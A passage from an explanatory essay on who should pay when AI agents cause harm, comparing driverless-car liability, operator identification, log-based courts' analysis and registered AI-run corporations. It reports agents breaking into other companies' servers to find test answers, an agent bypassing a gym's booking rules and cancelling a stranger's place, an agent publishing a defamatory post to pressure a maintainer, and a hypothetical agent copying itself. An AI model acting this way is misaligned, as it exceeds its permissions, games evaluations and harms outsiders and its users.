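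Paying victims first would help the florist most. An insurer would pay the £40,000 and then argue with the accounting firm and the developer about whose fault it was. The florist would no longer need to examine how the agent works or prove that the firm was careless.

Other parts of the system for cars have no equivalent for AI agents yet. A regulator authorises a driverless car for particular roads and conditions and can withdraw permission. Nobody had to license the accountants' agent, which could be keeping books one day and negotiating contracts the next. Car owners have to carry insurance in most places, while operators of agents generally don't. Harm by an agent can also be harder to detect. A crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and sensor recordings, but an intrusion may leave only computer logs, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the intrusion.

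The human standard is also harder to establish for AI agents than for cars. Researchers can compare crashes per mile for driverless cars and human drivers because police have recorded human crashes for decades. They could count an accounting agent's wrong payments per million, but firms don't have to report how often their bookkeepers make the same mistake. For an agent that does many different jobs, there may be no single number to compare.

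Judging a break-in doesn't require such statistics, because a careful employee never breaks into another company's servers to find the answers to a test, whereas even careful drivers sometimes crash. But Britain's method of ignoring the driver's state of mind works because most traffic offences don't depend on it, while hacking and theft do. A court that asked whether OpenAI's agents had done something that would be a crime for a person, but assumed that nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind, would answer no. Lawmakers who wanted to copy the British approach would have to define a new infraction, such as an agent entering a computer without its owner's permission, and attach a civil penalty to it. Limiting the rule to agents would avoid penalising an honest security tester who typed in the wrong address.

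## Which company or person counts as the operator

A new British law will require one company to accept responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the car can go on the road. Nobody has to do that for a software agent. A parity rule would make the operator answer for what the agent does, but several companies and people may have helped run it, so a court would have to decide which of them counts as the operator.

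### One accident and four possible defendants

Suppose a two-person software firm downloads an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for anyone to copy and change. The firm adapts the model into an agent that manages customer lists and runs it on servers rented from a cloud company. A dog groomer who subscribes to the service tells the agent to update the salon's customer list. The agent finds a flaw in the database of a veterinary clinic that none of these parties has dealt with. It compares the two lists and overwrites the clinic's records with the groomer's older ones. The clinic spends £30,000 restoring them.

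The software firm started the program and the groomer started the task, so each could count as the operator. Either could have stopped it, and so could the cloud company by switching off the server.

| If liability follows | Who pays the clinic | What the rule would encourage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The developer | Safer models | The developer can't monitor or recall the copy |
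| Running the agent | The software firm, or the cloud company if supplying servers counts | Tighter permissions and monitoring | The firm may have no money |
| Giving the instruction | The groomer | Careful instructions, or doing the work by hand | The software firm has less reason to improve the agent |
| Being best placed to prevent the harm | Probably the software firm | The cheapest precaution that works | A court has to investigate every case |

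The developer's training shapes how the model behaves, but the software firm may have undone some of that training. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a case in which other people removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had released publicly. Making developers pay for harm done by such copies could discourage open releases.

A cloud company that only rents out machines usually doesn't know what its customers' programs are doing. Making it pay for harm those programs cause would push it to inspect customers' private work or turn small customers away. A cloud company that runs the model itself and receives every instruction could watch for break-ins much more easily.

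The lawyer Guido Calabresi called the party who could prevent an accident most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a £30,000 loss, an average of £3,000 a year. The groomer could prevent the loss by watching the agent work, but that would cost £8,000 in staff time. The software firm could spend £500 a year making the agent ask before it changes anybody else's records, so the firm looks like the right party to pay.

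But the developer might be able to train the same caution into the model for £200,000 a year. That would be unreasonable for one firm, but if 1,000 firms use the model, it comes to £200 each. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider, provided the firms don't train the caution out. The clinic can't know any of this when it decides whom to sue.

A court can also divide the damages. Suppose it finds the software firm 70% responsible, the developer 20% and the groomer 10%. Their shares of the £30,000 are £21,000, £6,000 and £3,000. If the firm is insolvent and the others owe only their own shares, the clinic gets £9,000. Under English law, the clinic could normally collect the full £30,000 from any of them, and that defendant could then try to recover the others' shares. This protects the clinic, but the developer could end up paying almost all of the damages because it has the most money.

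### The gym booking and the Matplotlib post

The Australian whose agent reportedly broke into a gym's booking system had more control than the groomer. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in*, identifies him as Andrew Bird, from Melbourne. In April 2026 he was using OpenClaw, software that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and lets it carry out tasks. He said the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

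Bird asked the agent to book his gym classes, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed, according to the news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It tried cancelling the first person's place, and the cancellation went through. Bird told it to undo this, but it couldn't. He then had it write a report warning about the flaw.

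Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes the cancellation as something the user hadn't explicitly approved. But Bird already knew the agent had broken one of the gym's rules when he asked it for another favour. An employer who did the same with a human assistant would find it hard to put all the blame on the assistant.

Other people could also have prevented the incident. In Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the computing professor Niusha Shafiabady criticises OpenClaw for giving models powerful tools without strong safeguards, and the booking system for not checking who was cancelling. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, says that any similar software could have done the same and that the latest models from leading laboratories would usually refuse.

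None of these accounts mentions a charge, legal claim or penalty against anyone. The victim lost only a place in a queue, a loss that would hardly justify a lawsuit. The story also depends largely on Bird, who works in the AI business, has deleted his blog post about it and declined to be interviewed by the BBC.

In the other case, the victim knew what the agent had done but not who was running it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

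The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts and switched between several AI models. The operator apologised to Shambaugh but denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared.

This operator had plenty of control. *Acting with AI* says the operator reportedly let the agent find bugs, submit code, answer comments and blog, with very little instruction. The operator could easily have required approval for each blog post. The companies whose models the agent used had much less control, since none of them would have seen all of its work.

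Shambaugh received an apology from an anonymous person, whom he couldn't name in a lawsuit. American courts let people sue an unknown defendant and then ask websites to reveal who owns an account, but that takes money, and the account details may be false.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

The veterinary clinic could easily find the groomer, because its records are now full of the salon's customers. The groomer is therefore the obvious person to blame, despite having only asked for an up-to-date list.

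The person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for harm it causes and so protect the company that designed it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver in Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, is a partial example, because prosecutors charged her and not Uber, though she had been careless too.

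A fairer rule would base responsibility on both control and understanding. The groomer could have stopped the agent but didn't know there was a reason to. The developer understands how its model tends to behave but can't control this copy. The software firm chose the agent's tools and permissions and could have tested how the agent used them, so the firm should bear most of the responsibility. Bird should bear more than the groomer, because he had just seen his agent get round the gym's limit.

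The rule has to count what people should have understood as well as what they actually understood. Otherwise the software firm could reduce its liability by never testing its agent.

### What a court could learn from the log

Agents can log the instructions they receive, the steps they plan and the tools they use. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao proposes that courts use these logs to work out who controlled the step that caused the harm. Yao distinguishes between tool use, joint planning and an agent departing from its task on its own, and compares each with an existing area of law.

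| What the person and the agent were doing | Example | Who would usually be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person directs every step | Editing a text with AI | The maker, if a defect in the tool caused the harm |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the method | An agent arranges a speaking slot | Whoever gave the agent its powers without suitable limits |
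| Joint planning: the agent advises and the person acts | Lawyers cite cases that ChatGPT invented | The lawyers if the system warned them to check, or partly the developer if it presented the cases as real |
| Departure: the agent adopts a goal nobody gave it | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | The developer |

In a real case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

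*Acting with AI* compares a user like Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. The client chooses the result and the contractor chooses the method, so the client generally doesn't have to pay for harm the method causes. The employer analogy has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes the person the agent works for pay. A victim can sue a human contractor but not an agent, so Yao moves the liability to the company that built or deployed the agent.

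To tell these situations apart, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had?
- Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected an outsider, and did the agent take it without asking?

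The groomer set a goal, and to pursue it the agent entered the clinic's database without permission and changed an outsider's records without asking. An unauthorised method still counts as joint planning if it serves the user's goal, so this wasn't a departure. The groomer would probably owe nothing, because they neither chose nor approved the method. The framework often groups developers and deployers together, which leaves open how the model's developer and the software firm should divide the damages. But the firm gave the agent its powers, so the framework's reasoning suggests that the firm should pay.

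A court can also judge each stage of an incident separately. In the Matplotlib case, the operator set a lawful goal. The agent departed from that goal when it responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack, which it published without anyone reviewing it. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there had been warning signs.

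*Acting with AI* proposes a standard of care for developers that would require an agent to get confirmation before any high-risk step, show how reliable its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode would take on more of the responsibility, but that wouldn't excuse an agent that then invented damaging claims about someone. Yao accepts that users might approve everything out of habit, and nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

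Because the party most likely to be liable often keeps the log, Yao would let courts assume that anything missing from a company's records would have hurt its case. That should be effective against a software firm with a product to defend. It would do little against the Matplotlib operator, who ran the agent privately and can't be ordered to hand over anything until somebody identifies them.

### Agents without a traceable owner

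Suppose the software firm's agent had deleted the clinic's records instead of replacing them with the groomer's. The clinic would have only a log of connections from a rented server, with no customer names to trace. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July before OpenAI admitted its role.

Arbel and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

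The authors call linking each action to a responsible human "thin" identification and compare it to the checks banks make on new customers. A public register would record who is responsible for each agent, and the agent would show a digital credential that a business could check in milliseconds. The business wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could. Agents taking significant actions would eventually have to register, and businesses would have to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share the liability.

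An agent that breaks into the clinic's systems through a flaw won't present a credential, so registration would help the clinic mainly if the agent had to identify itself somewhere else, such as when renting a server. The paper mentions access to computing power as one place where governments could enforce the rules. A cloud company could then have a duty to know who its customers are without having to pay for all the harm their agents cause. But somebody who runs an open-weight model on a home computer would avoid that check.

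### Corporations run by AI agents

Finding the owner doesn't help much if the owner has no money. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI agents, called the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would list its owners. The US states of Wyoming and Tennessee already have laws that come close to this, recognising organisations partly governed by software.

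One agent would hold the A-corp's master key, a secret code that proves it has authority. That agent could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Whatever an agent did with a valid credential would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't argue that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Under the proposal, however, the A-corp has legally "done nothing" if the credential isn't used. Taken literally, that would let the A-corp escape liability for a break-in in which the agent never used its credential, so lawmakers would need a different rule for harm to strangers.

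The proposal is also meant to influence the agents themselves. They need money to achieve their goals, partly to pay for the computing power they run on. A lawsuit would take some of that money, so the authors expect capable agents to avoid causing harm. They also expect badly run A-corps to go broke and disappear. That assumes agents weigh costs sensibly and care about more than the task in front of them, but OpenAI's agents spent days attacking Hugging Face for answers that most of them already had.

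An obvious objection is that an A-corp would protect its owners. They would have limited liability under the proposal, so they could normally lose only what they had put into the company. If the software firm's agent belonged to an A-corp with £5,000, the clinic would collect £5,000 and bear the other £25,000. The firm's two owners may already have this protection, since most such firms are limited companies. The change would matter more for people like Bird, who run agents in their own names and currently risk their savings.

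Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability can still lose their whole stake, and that they stay personally liable if they order the wrongdoing or carelessly create a harmful system. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay when a company has too little money for the risks it takes or is a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues argue that making the owner pay wouldn't deter anything where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. They add that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, and that lawmakers could reduce or remove it if it worked badly.

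The point about deterrence doesn't account for the clinic, which needs the money however careful the owner was, or for the owner's choice to run the agent at all. Courts can also be reluctant to pierce the corporate veil and hold an owner personally liable. In a 1966 case, a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly controlled ten companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting up the business and carrying so little insurance didn't by themselves make him personally liable.

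An owner of AI agents could do the same with hundreds of A-corps. The authors think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, but that cost would have to exceed the savings. Requiring insurance for registration would protect the clinic more reliably.
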